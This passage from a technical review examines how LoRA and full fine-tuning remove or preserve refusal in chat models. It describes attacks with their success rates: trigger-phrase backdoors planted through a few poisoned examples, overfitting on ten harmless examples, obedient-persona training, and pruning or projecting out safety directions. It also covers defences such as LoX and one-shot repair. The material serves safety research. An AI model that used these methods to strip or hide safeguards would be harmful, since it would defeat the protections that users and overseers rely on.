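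The most useful later comparison comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments. They trained two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with LoRA on 5,000 examples. When all of the examples were harmless, the trained models refused 95% and 99% of 100 harmful requests. When 250 of the examples (5%) showed compliance with harmful requests, they refused only 4% and 6%. SaLoRA, a version of LoRA meant to preserve safety, raised these refusal rates only to 16% and 12%.

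This comparison suggests that low-rank training does not remove refusal by itself. Training with the same method left refusal intact or stronger when the data was harmless, and nearly eliminated it when a few hundred examples taught the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

In another test by Li and colleagues, harmful training made models comply only with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. They trained rank-64 adapters on 440 examples, 20 of which combined a harmful request, the trigger and a compliant answer. When they added the trigger to 50 harmful requests, the Llama chat model complied with 82% and the Qwen chat model with 56%. Neither complied with any of the same requests without the trigger. Both models still refused in general but had learned an exception. If the training had simply erased refusal, they would have complied without the trigger too.

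A model can keep most of its task performance after this kind of training, as happened after the rank-one edit. Li and colleagues combined a rank-16 adapter trained on harmful examples with a separate adapter trained for an ordinary task. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on 99 test requests fell from about 98% to about 10%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 73.4% to 72.4%, so checking the task score alone would not have revealed the loss of refusal.

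These experiments show that ranks 16 and 64 are enough for harmful fine-tuning to remove refusal, but they don't identify the smallest rank that works. Trained rank-one adapters appear mainly in research on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrowly harmful training, not loss of refusal. The experiments also don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same harmful data, so they don't show whether a low rank gives any protection.

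### Ten harmless examples

The most dramatic results for benign fine-tuning come from *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained rank-8 adapters for seven chat models on 5 to 200 harmless examples from Alpaca. It then gave each model 50 harmful requests and measured compliance using a combination of text matching and Llama Guard. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

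| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

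Five of the models were safe by this test before training, and all five complied with at least 94% of the requests after training on ten examples. Four of them had barely changed after five examples, so most of their shift came between five and ten. This sudden jump fits the idea that most refusals depend on the same choice of opening words.

Llama and Mistral provide weaker evidence because they already complied with 30% and 84% of requests before training, which left little refusal to remove in Mistral. Even within one experiment, more harmless training doesn't always mean less refusal. Gemma complied with every request after training on 10 to 150 examples, but after 200 it complied with only 68% on average, and individual runs ranged from 48% to 80%.

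A score of 50 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 93%, though that uncertainty hardly matters when the starting rate was near zero.

Lee and colleagues also tested removing a direction from the activations. They used a different judge and different requests, so the two sets of figures can't be combined. This test counted refusals on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful prompts. Before any change, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14% of requests in this test, and it complied harmfully with 30% in the other. Removing the direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified, at a single layer instead of throughout the model, lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate from 86% to 68%. Removing a random direction left it at 86%. Gemma's rate fell only from 96% to 92%, which could be chance. These effects are much weaker than the near-total loss of refusal after LoRA training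 on ten harmless examples, but the edit was also much narrower than the one Arditi and colleagues made.

### Other harmless training leaves refusal alone

Li and colleagues also used Alpaca and found nearly the opposite. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of harmful requests before LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples and 95% afterwards. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate went from 100% to 99%.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score, which was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. Lee and colleagues also trained this model on 100 Alpaca examples but found that it then complied with every harmful request, so at most one of the two results can be typical of training on 100 harmless examples.

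The models' starting points may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues recorded 30% compliance for Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning, which is oddly high. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found 5.1% of the same model's answers harmful, and its predecessor refused 95% of requests in tests by Arditi and colleagues. Something in the test by Lee and colleagues, possibly the requests or their format, seems to have weakened refusal before any fine-tuning. But this can't be the full explanation, because the three Qwen models started near zero compliance in the same test and still ended at 100%.

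A model's refusal rate before fine-tuning also limits what a test can find. A model that refuses 82% of requests can improve, and harmless instruction data may well make its refusals more consistent, whereas a model that refuses 100% can only stay the same or get worse. The same model's starting rate also varies greatly with the requests used. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B before fine-tuning refused 82% of one set, 74% of another, and at most 2% of a set written to get around refusal.

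### Some harmless data work against refusal

Harmless training data can differ widely in its effect on safety. *Safety Offset Learning* describes four sets of harmless requests that the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time before training. After LoRA training on helpful answers to each set, the harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The more often the model had wrongly refused the requests, the more harmful its later answers became. This makes sense, since each helpful answer to a request the model would have refused trains it slightly not to refuse.

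Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning a model on harmless questions damaged its safety much less when the answers came from the model itself than when humans wrote them. A model has little to learn from answers it would already give, so this result suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

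The amount of training might explain why Alpaca's effects differed so much between studies, which neither finding explains. Li and colleagues went through their 5,000 examples once. With only a handful of examples, training may fit those answers very closely, and the model could learn to open every reply in the same cooperative way. The answers that Lee and colleagues print from Gemma after training all begin with "Sure, here is". Li and colleagues also tested an attack that deliberately overfits a model to ten harmless examples. It cut the refusal rate of the Llama chat model from 74% to 6% and that of the Qwen chat model from 100% to 22%. This result makes the sharp drop after ten examples in *SKIN-DEEP* easier to believe, though the attack used full fine-tuning and so isn't evidence about LoRA.

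Longer training doesn't always make a model less safe. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at ranks 16 and 64, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, the two larger models were about as safe as they had been at the start on the datasets that didn't make their answers incoherent. Studies of the same run could therefore disagree about whether benign fine-tuning damages safety, depending on whether they measured it after two passes or five.

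Maths training gives similarly mixed results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, though the loss was smaller than after harmful fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw only a slight rise in Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness rate.

### What the scorers count

Li and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%, a net change of 13 answers out of 100. Some of those answers could have been safe both before and after training, if the model declined in unusual words before and used a stock phrase afterward. So the evidence that harmless training improved refusal is weaker than the evidence that it didn't destroy it.

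Lee and colleagues looked for harmful content, which is closer to what matters, but part of their scoring relied on Llama Guard, which often mistakes incoherent answers for unsafe ones. This probably didn't produce the main result, because the excerpts from Gemma's answers are coherent. The scoring error would also have to be enormous to make a model that refuses nearly everything appear to comply with nearly everything.

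Both sets of results are probably real, and whether benign LoRA training removes refusal probably depends on the model, the examples and how closely training fits them. Nobody has yet put the adapters from the conflicting studies through the same safety test. Until someone does, the finding that ten harmless examples remove refusal is best read as evidence that this can happen, not that it usually does.

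## The view that safety is itself a low-rank change

One explanation of the mismatch is that safety training is itself close to a low-rank update, so another low-rank update can easily undo refusal. If safety training changes a model in only a few directions, a LoRA adapter that also has only a few directions can cancel that change. Knowledge and reasoning presumably depend on far more directions, so the same adapter would make the model forget little of them.

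Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest a version of this view in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They find that only a small part of a chat model's weights seems to serve safety alone, and think this may explain why a small amount of fine-tuning removes refusal. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a more precise hypothesis in *LoX*, which is that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest singular directions of the weight update from safety training. They call the space spanned by those directions the safety subspace.

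### Cancelling one direction or one of 500

Suppose safety training adds a single rank-one term to a weight matrix, with strength s, output direction u and input direction v:

W_chat = W_base + s · uvᵀ

If we ignore the scaling constant, a rank-one adapter with B = −s·u and A = vᵀ has the product −s·uvᵀ. Adding it restores W_base exactly, however large s is.

Now suppose a skill consists of 500 such terms, each of strength 1, with all their directions at right angles. Its squared norm is 500. A rank-one adapter can cancel one term, or 0.2% of the squared norm, and a rank-16 adapter can cancel 16 terms, or 3.2%. By the Eckart–Young theorem on matrix approximation, no adapter of the same rank can cancel more.

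However, this limits only how much an adapter can cancel, and an adapter can also do damage by adding something new. A rank-one term of strength 1,000 would leave all 500 terms of the skill in place, but its output would be much larger than theirs on almost any input. So low rank alone can't explain why general abilities survive.

Wei and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they removed one output direction out of 4,096 from the weight matrices of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They chose the direction that carried most of the output during refusals. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to 0.38, barely above the score of about 0.375 expected from guessing.

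### Separating refusal from general ability

The direction that matters most for refusals may be one that the model uses for all its writing. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for directions that matter for refusals and not for much else. They ran harmful requests and refusals through the model and recorded each weight matrix's output on the refusal tokens. They then used singular value decomposition to order the output directions by how much of this output each accounted for. They repeated this with ordinary instructions and answers to get a second ordering for general ability, or utility.

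They then removed only the part of the leading safety directions that lay outside the leading utility directions:

W′ = W − (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Here Πˢ keeps the part of an output that lies in the chosen safety directions, Πᵘ does the same for the utility directions, and I leaves an output unchanged. Suppose a layer has two outputs, its main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its main utility direction is (1, 0). An output of (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction, so removing that direction would leave (0, 0) and lose the 3 in the utility direction, which general ability depends on. The formula removes only (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0).

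In one version, Wei and colleagues protected the 96 leading utility directions of each matrix and removed the part of the 6 leading safety directions that lay outside them. The share of 100 plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about zero to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. In the five best versions, which removed 6 to 96 directions, 65% to 71% of plain requests succeeded and accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59. When the researchers added text designed to defeat refusal, at least 97% succeeded.

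The separation was much less clean in the 13-billion-weight model. Four of the five best edits kept accuracy between 0.60 and 0.62, but only 30% to 41% of plain requests succeeded. The fifth raised that figure to 91% but cut accuracy to 0.52. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense would count. Their multiple-choice accuracy tests would not reveal it.

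Wei and colleagues also tested individual weights, which they call neurons. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing 2.4% of the weights raised attack success on plain requests to 92% and lowered accuracy to 0.51, about a third of the way from the original accuracy to guessing. This shows that refusal depends on relatively few weights, but zeroing scattered entries is usually a high-rank change, so it isn't evidence that safety is low-rank.

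Neither experiment shows what safety training changed, because Wei and colleagues worked only with finished chat models. A direction that refusals depend on could come from pretraining, for example if it helps the model recognise a harmful request. The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could also come from pretraining. Refusal could depend on a few directions even if safety training had altered thousands.

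### How many directions safety training changes

Measuring the update from safety training requires the model from just before the training and the one from just after. Perin and colleagues produced such pairs by giving base models preference training on 22,500 to 65,600 examples. They split each matrix's update into singular directions, added only the strongest few back to the base model, and tested the result on 100 harmful requests. For one Llama 2 model, the six strongest directions reduced the attack success rate to zero, as the full update did. For the other models, including two based on Mistral 7B, three were enough.

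This is probably the best evidence for the low-rank view, because it concerns the safety update itself. But the test is easy to pass, because the scorer counted an answer as a successful attack only if it received the worst of five harmfulness grades. A model that said little of use would therefore look safe, and the safety-trained Llama models were not very useful to begin with, scoring 1.36 and 2.08 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. A few directions may be enough to make a model decline requests indiscriminately, but it could take more to make it refuse harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones.

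Most of the update also lay outside those few directions. In the Llama models, the ten strongest directions accounted for 39% to 47% of the update's norm, or roughly 15% to 22% of its squared norm. Even the strongest 500 accounted for only slightly more than four-fifths of the norm.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used full fine-tuning to train a 14-billion-weight reasoning model to refuse, and found that the update was spread even more widely across directions. They measured its stable rank, which is the squared norm of the update divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. An update with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50. In most layers the stable rank was between about 40 and 100, so the strongest direction held only 1% to 2.5% of the squared norm, which is the most a rank-one adapter could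 cancel.

So ordinary safety training is not a low-rank change to the weights. At most, a few directions of that change produce most of the refusal behavior, in which case an adapter would only need to undo those.

Even this weaker claim depends on refusal stopping when the strongest directions are cancelled, and Perin and colleagues showed only that those directions are enough to produce refusal. If the weaker directions could also produce it alone, cancelling the top six would do little to stop refusal. One could test this by subtracting the top six from the finished model and checking whether it still refuses.

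Perin and colleagues instead tested the effect of strengthening those directions. Their method, LoX, adds a further 1.25 times the leading part of the safety update to the model before fine-tuning. With the six leading directions strengthened, the attack success rate was 9% instead of 63% after harmful fine-tuning, and 7% instead of 52% after fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Strengthening the whole update gave less protection than strengthening only its leading directions, which suggests that these directions matter most.

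But the protection was uneven. For Mistral models fine-tuned on Alpaca, LoX lowered attack success rates by only three percentage points, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. It made the Llama model with the least safety training more vulnerable to fine-tuning that gives it an obedient persona. It also lowered the helpfulness score of the Llama model with the most safety training from 2.08 to 1.79 before any fine-tuning, and some of that model's printed refusals are just the word "No".

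### Refusal from a rank-one adapter

Experiments that use LoRA to install refusal also support this view. Xue and Mirzasoleiman took three models with 7 to 14 billion weights that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and complied with many harmful requests. They trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-one adapters on the feed-forward layers. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and mostly preserved their performance on mathematics, science and programming, which full fine-tuning reduced. In tests of several ranks on the largest model, rank one gave the best balance of safety and mathematics, and nearly the best balance of safety and science.

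This shows that a rank-one change can be enough to make a model refuse, but not that safety training normally makes such a change. The full fine-tuning runs in the same study are evidence that it doesn't. Safety is also not the only behaviour that can be trained at low rank. Rank one was enough for Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though mathematical reasoning is the kind of ability that should be widely spread if the low-rank view is right. The rank needed to adjust a behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of how many directions the model uses to carry it out.

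Xue and Mirzasoleiman also give a mathematical version of the argument, for a linear model that learns an old task and then a new one. Let C be the loss of a model that knows nothing about a task, r the rank of the adapter, and d_new the stable rank of the new task. After LoRA training, the loss on the new task is at least

C · (1 − r/d_new)

By the same calculation used earlier for cancelling a skill, training a rank-one adapter on a task spread evenly over 500 directions leaves at least 499/500 of the loss.

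The result for the old task is more interesting. If the new task needs only m directions, the adapter has r − m to spare, and the loss on the old task is at most

C · (r − m)/d_old

plus a negligible amount, where d_old is the old task's stable rank. Spare directions do damage because the inputs of the old task appear in the new data as faint noise. The best model for the new data ignores this noise, and it can do so only by erasing what it learned for the old task. Full fine-tuning erases all of it, while an adapter can erase only as many directions as it has to spare.

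Xue and Mirzasoleiman treat reasoning as the old task and refusal as the new one. If refusal is the old task and occupies a single direction, their results imply that one spare direction is enough to erase it completely, while a skill spread equally over 500 directions would lose at most 0.2%. This is a precise form of the low-rank view, and it could apply to benign fine-tuning, where the new data have nothing to do with refusal.

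The theory is a poor model of harmful fine-tuning because it assumes that the two tasks use separate input directions, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains new answers to the same requests the model used to refuse. The theory also describes the end of training, but the faint noise would make erasure slow, so a short run might stop long before the erasure mattered.

The theory predicts that LoRA will do worse when the ability it should preserve occupies few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by training a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse while trying to preserve its ability to follow instructions, which they assume is simpler than reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between refusal and instruction-following. But they didn't measure how many directions instruction-following occupies, and this model was much smaller than the others, so its size could explain the result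 equally well.

### A nearly separate safety subspace

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA did preserve the abilities of larger instruction-tuned models. They trained chat models on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) paired with safe answers. The table gives the share of one benchmark's jailbreaks that worked, accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and accuracy on 500 maths problems.

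| Model | Refusal training | Jailbreaks that worked | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

After full fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 9.3% on MMLU, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so forgotten facts can't be the whole explanation. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be excessive refusal.

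They attribute LoRA's advantage to the directions it changes. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original matrix, and recorded the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. In the matrices with the most overlap, it was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses. The LoRA updates were larger than the full ones in most layers, so smaller updates can't explain why LoRA did less damage.

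The low overlap is less remarkable than it sounds. The input directions of a LoRA update come from the matrix A, which starts with random values, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The highest of several thousand cosines between random directions would not be far below 0.1. The comparison also covers only the eight strongest directions of the original matrix, although the model uses many others.

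Comparing safety with other subjects gives better evidence that refusal is special. Mou and colleagues trained adapters for finance and programming on the same Llama model, with 4,000 examples each. These adapters overlapped more with the model's main directions than the safety adapter did and reduced general performance more. All three started from random values, so the difference must come from training, though it could reflect the style of the examples as well as their subject.

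The overlap of more than 0.4 after full fine-tuning may be the most important figure for the cancellation argument. It suggests that refusals learned in the ordinary way share directions with the model's other abilities. The researchers found a separate subspace only when they used an adapter, and its small size was also a product of the method. At every rank they tried from 4 to 20, the number of directions with appreciable strength equalled the rank they had allowed.

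### When the adapter learns the wrong directions

If refusal needs only a few directions, LoRA should be able to teach it as well as full fine-tuning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, say that LoRA consistently falls short. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman among others, although that study reports comparable safety. The gap in Wang, Ma and colleagues' own results is small and inconsistent. On test requests similar to the training data, a two-billion-weight Gemma model gave safe answers 87.6% of the time after rank-16 LoRA and 89.2% after full fine-tuning. The corresponding figures were 92.4% and 92.2% for a nine-billion-weight Gemma model, and 92.0% and 92.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate set of harmful requests, all three models gave somewhat more harmful answers after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

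Wang and colleagues then improved LoRA without raising the rank. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, most of which are meant to represent a single concept. They picked the features that differed most between safe and unsafe answers and initialized the adapter's matrix B with the corresponding directions. The shares of safe answers rose to 96.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%, well above those for full fine-tuning. This supports the claim that refusal can be low-rank. Sixteen directions were clearly enough, so where LoRA fell short, training probably failed to find suitable ones.

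### Does fine-tuning cancel the safety update?

The evidence so far concerns what a low-rank update could do. On this view, ordinary fine-tuning actually removes refusal by working against the safety update. Perin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their Llama models on GSM8K maths problems. They measured each model's total change from the base model, first after safety training and again after maths training, and calculated the share of that change's norm that lay in the ten strongest safety directions. In the model with the least safety training, the share fell from 0.43 to 0.17 and the attack success rate rose from zero to 53%. In the model with the most, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and the attack success rate rose to 15%.

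The share could drop because fine-tuning cancels part of the safety update, or because it adds a change outside the subspace. Suppose the part of the safety update inside the subspace has norm 3 and the part outside has norm 4, so the total norm is 5 and the share is 0.6. If maths training adds a change entirely outside the subspace and raises the total norm to 15, the share falls to 0.2, even though the part inside still has norm 3.

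A rough calculation suggests that this may be most of what happened. In the model with the least safety training, a maths update 2.4 times as large as the safety update and pointing in random directions would lower the share to about 0.17 for the top 10 directions, 0.28 for the top 100 and 0.43 for the top 500. The measured values were 0.17, 0.30 and 0.45. The multiple of 2.4 was chosen to fit the first value, but the other two are also close. An update with no particular tendency to oppose the safety directions would therefore produce roughly the pattern that Perin and colleagues found.

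LoX's success also leaves open whether fine-tuning subtracts from the safety directions or adds a competing tendency to comply. Strengthening those directions would help in both cases, because more would remain after subtraction and a stronger tendency to refuse would be harder to outweigh. Wei and colleagues tried to protect refusal by freezing safety-critical weights and mostly failed, which suggests that fine-tuning can get around the original mechanism without changing it.

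### One example that restores refusal

If harmful fine-tuning pushes a model back along a few safety directions, a small push the other way should repair it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report such a repair in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them on a single example of refusing a request to bypass security checks. Harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%. The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples. It left accuracy on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, so the models had not started refusing everything.

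Zhang and colleagues explain this through the gradient, which gives the direction in which a training step moves the weights. In four models, the 20 strongest singular directions of the safety gradient held 86% to 95% of its squared norm. The directions from a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with those from a batch of safety examples (0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1), so training on one refusal would move the weights in much the same way as training on hundreds.

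Neither measurement shows anything specific to safety. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so any short example has a low-rank gradient, whatever its topic. The overlap score also tends to rise with the number of directions in the batch gradient, because a larger subspace contains more of any smaller one. Zhang and colleagues don't report either measurement for short examples on other topics, such as cooking or grammar, which would show how much of the result is due to safety.

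The choice of example also mattered more than we would expect from a single shared direction. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of 95.2%. The three general refusals lowered that rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and one about hate and violence only to 12.4%.

A single short refusal can repair the model, but it can't teach the model which other requests are harmful. The model must have kept that knowledge through harmful fine-tuning, whether from safety training or from pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly how the model responds to requests it can still recognise as harmful. This change could well be low-rank, but it needn't be the reverse of the safety update.

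## The view that removing refusal is new learning, not forgetting

Another explanation is that a model that complies with harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning has simply learned its new task. This explanation doesn't depend on how the weights store refusal. Researchers who study forgetting measure abilities that the new data didn't address. For example, when Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Python, its worse performance on HellaSwag was a side effect. On this view, the findings that LoRA forgets less and that it removes refusal don't conflict, because only the first is about forgetting.

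The loss of an old behaviour is targeted if the new data teach its opposite, and collateral if it is a side effect of learning something else. No training method can teach a model the new data without causing the targeted loss. The probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1, so a model that has learned to comply 99% of the time can refuse at most 1% of the time, whatever the rank of the update. Collateral loss is not forced in this way. A model could in principle improve at Python and keep its full score on HellaSwag, so restricting the update can affect how much is lost.

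This arithmetic covers only the requests in the training data, but researchers test refusal on other requests. A model could learn to treat the training requests as exceptions, as Li and colleagues' models did with requests that contained a trigger phrase. So the view holds only if compliance also spreads to requests the model wasn't trained on. It clearly does when the training examples are harmful, probably because one general change is easier to learn than a list of exceptions.

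### A small change to the opening words

LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning mainly when there is a lot to learn, as with billions of tokens of Python. Complying with harmful requests requires very little learning, so this weakness does little to protect refusal. The model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and already follows harmless instructions, so only its default response to harmful requests has to change.

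Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this default depends mostly on the first few words of an answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For a base Gemma model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training can succeed just by making such openings likely.

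Safety training seems to do little more than that. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat models and their base versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. It means that the two factors in the probability of a harmful answer are very different:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

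Suppose the first factor is 1% and the second is 90%, so the model answers harmfully 0.9% of the time. If training raises the first factor to 95%, the total rises to 85.5%, even though the second factor hasn't changed. The second factor seems to be large in practice. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

Harmful fine-tuning changes the first factor very quickly. In a run on 100 harmful examples, the chat model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were both largest at the opening tokens. A rank-16 adapter has ample capacity for this kind of change, so it can remove refusal completely while learning very little Python.

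To test whether the opening tokens cause the loss of refusal, Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest. After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this penalty and 88.9% without it. A weak penalty on every token failed to preserve refusal, and a strong penalty on every token preserved it but ruined the model's ability to learn ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that the opening matters, and it fits the argument about targeted loss, because the penalty works by preventing the model from learning how the harmful examples begin.

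Shallowness can't fully explain why harmful fine-tuning removes refusal, however. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further to return to refusing after an answer had begun harmfully, which cut the share of harmful continuations after five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. This model kept more of its refusal when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning could still remove the refusal, though less completely in several cases. Deeper safety training therefore seems to protect mainly against losing refusal as a side effect of harmless fine-tuning. Other changes to safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in planned stages suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method at tokens 20 to 100.

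### Spurious forgetting

If harmful fine-tuning changes only a default, the abilities behind refusal should survive it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about forgetting in general in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They divide task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They call forgetting spurious if the model has lost only task alignment.

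To separate the two, they wrote biographies of 200,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

The models still contained the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues took models from various points in this training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so any correct answers had to come from what the model had learned earlier. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100% for models taken after the first 150 steps and 96% for those taken at the end. The early steps had changed the weights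 in nearly the same directions as the original question training, which suggests they were undoing it.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with refusal. Training the Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it an obedient persona reduced its safety score on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. Then training it on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99%. When they froze the bottom six layers during the persona training, 1.15% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards, instead of 99.8%. When they froze only three, about 80% succeeded. They present this as evidence of spurious forgetting and not as a defence, since someone who controls the training can choose not to freeze anything.

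The safety result is weaker evidence than the biographies, because a model can learn to refuse from a few refusals but can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Base models already continue a refusal opening sensibly, so ten examples might teach refusal even to a model that had never had safety training. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' single-example repair. A useful control would be to give a base model the same ten refusals and measure how much its safety score rises.

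Easy recovery also does not show that a loss was targeted. The loss here was sudden and almost entirely reversible, but it was collateral, because the questions about new people did not contradict anything the model had learned about the original ones. Spurious forgetting is therefore evidence that the underlying abilities survive, but not that losing refusal differs in kind from forgetting.

### What hides old answers

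*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) suggests how a model can lose access to knowledge it still has. The researchers trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for each group came from a separate list. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

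The collapse came from a shift in scores that all the old facts shared. Early in training, every new example pushes the model towards the same list of answers. Questions about old and new people share much of their wording, so the push also affects the old questions. Suppose the right answer to an old question leads every answer on the new list by 3 points in the model's internal scoring, and the shift adds 5 points to each of them. The right answer now loses by 2, although it still beats every other answer on its own list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

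The shift reversed once the model had learned the new facts individually, because the shift then interfered with those facts too. This didn't always happen in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of real facts recovered after training on invented people with arbitrary answers, but not after training on real products, where the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer. Palit and colleagues think the shift stayed in the second case because it still helped predict the new answers.

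They then removed the strongest singular direction from the update to each weight matrix. This largely restored recall of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random rank-one piece of the same size had no effect. The old facts had therefore survived the update, and the changes that hid them were concentrated in very few directions.

Palit and colleagues studied facts, not refusals, but refusals may behave similarly. Compliant answers share their openings, much as the new answers in that study shared a list, so training on them could produce a common shift that hides refusals. Compliance would remain useful throughout harmful fine-tuning, so nothing would reverse the shift. A low-rank adapter could easily make this change, while its low rank might still limit the slower damage to individual facts. If so, LoRA could preserve knowledge and still remove refusal, even if safety training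 was not low-rank.

### Harmless data and the lesson of compliance

The main objection to this view is that benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for severe loss of earlier learning. If refusal can disappear as a side effect, at least some of its loss is ordinary forgetting.

Defenders of the learning view can reply that instruction data teach compliance even when every request is harmless, because such data usually contain thousands of helpful answers and no refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* makes the most precise version of this argument, proposing that harmful data and damaging harmless data both teach the model to comply where it used to refuse, but on different requests. Answers to requests the model had wrongly refused do the most damage, which supports this proposal.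 However, the change doesn't always spread to harmful requests. In one experiment, the model had initially refused 94% of the harmless training requests, but an obvious feature of those requests let it learn a narrow exception. Only 5% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

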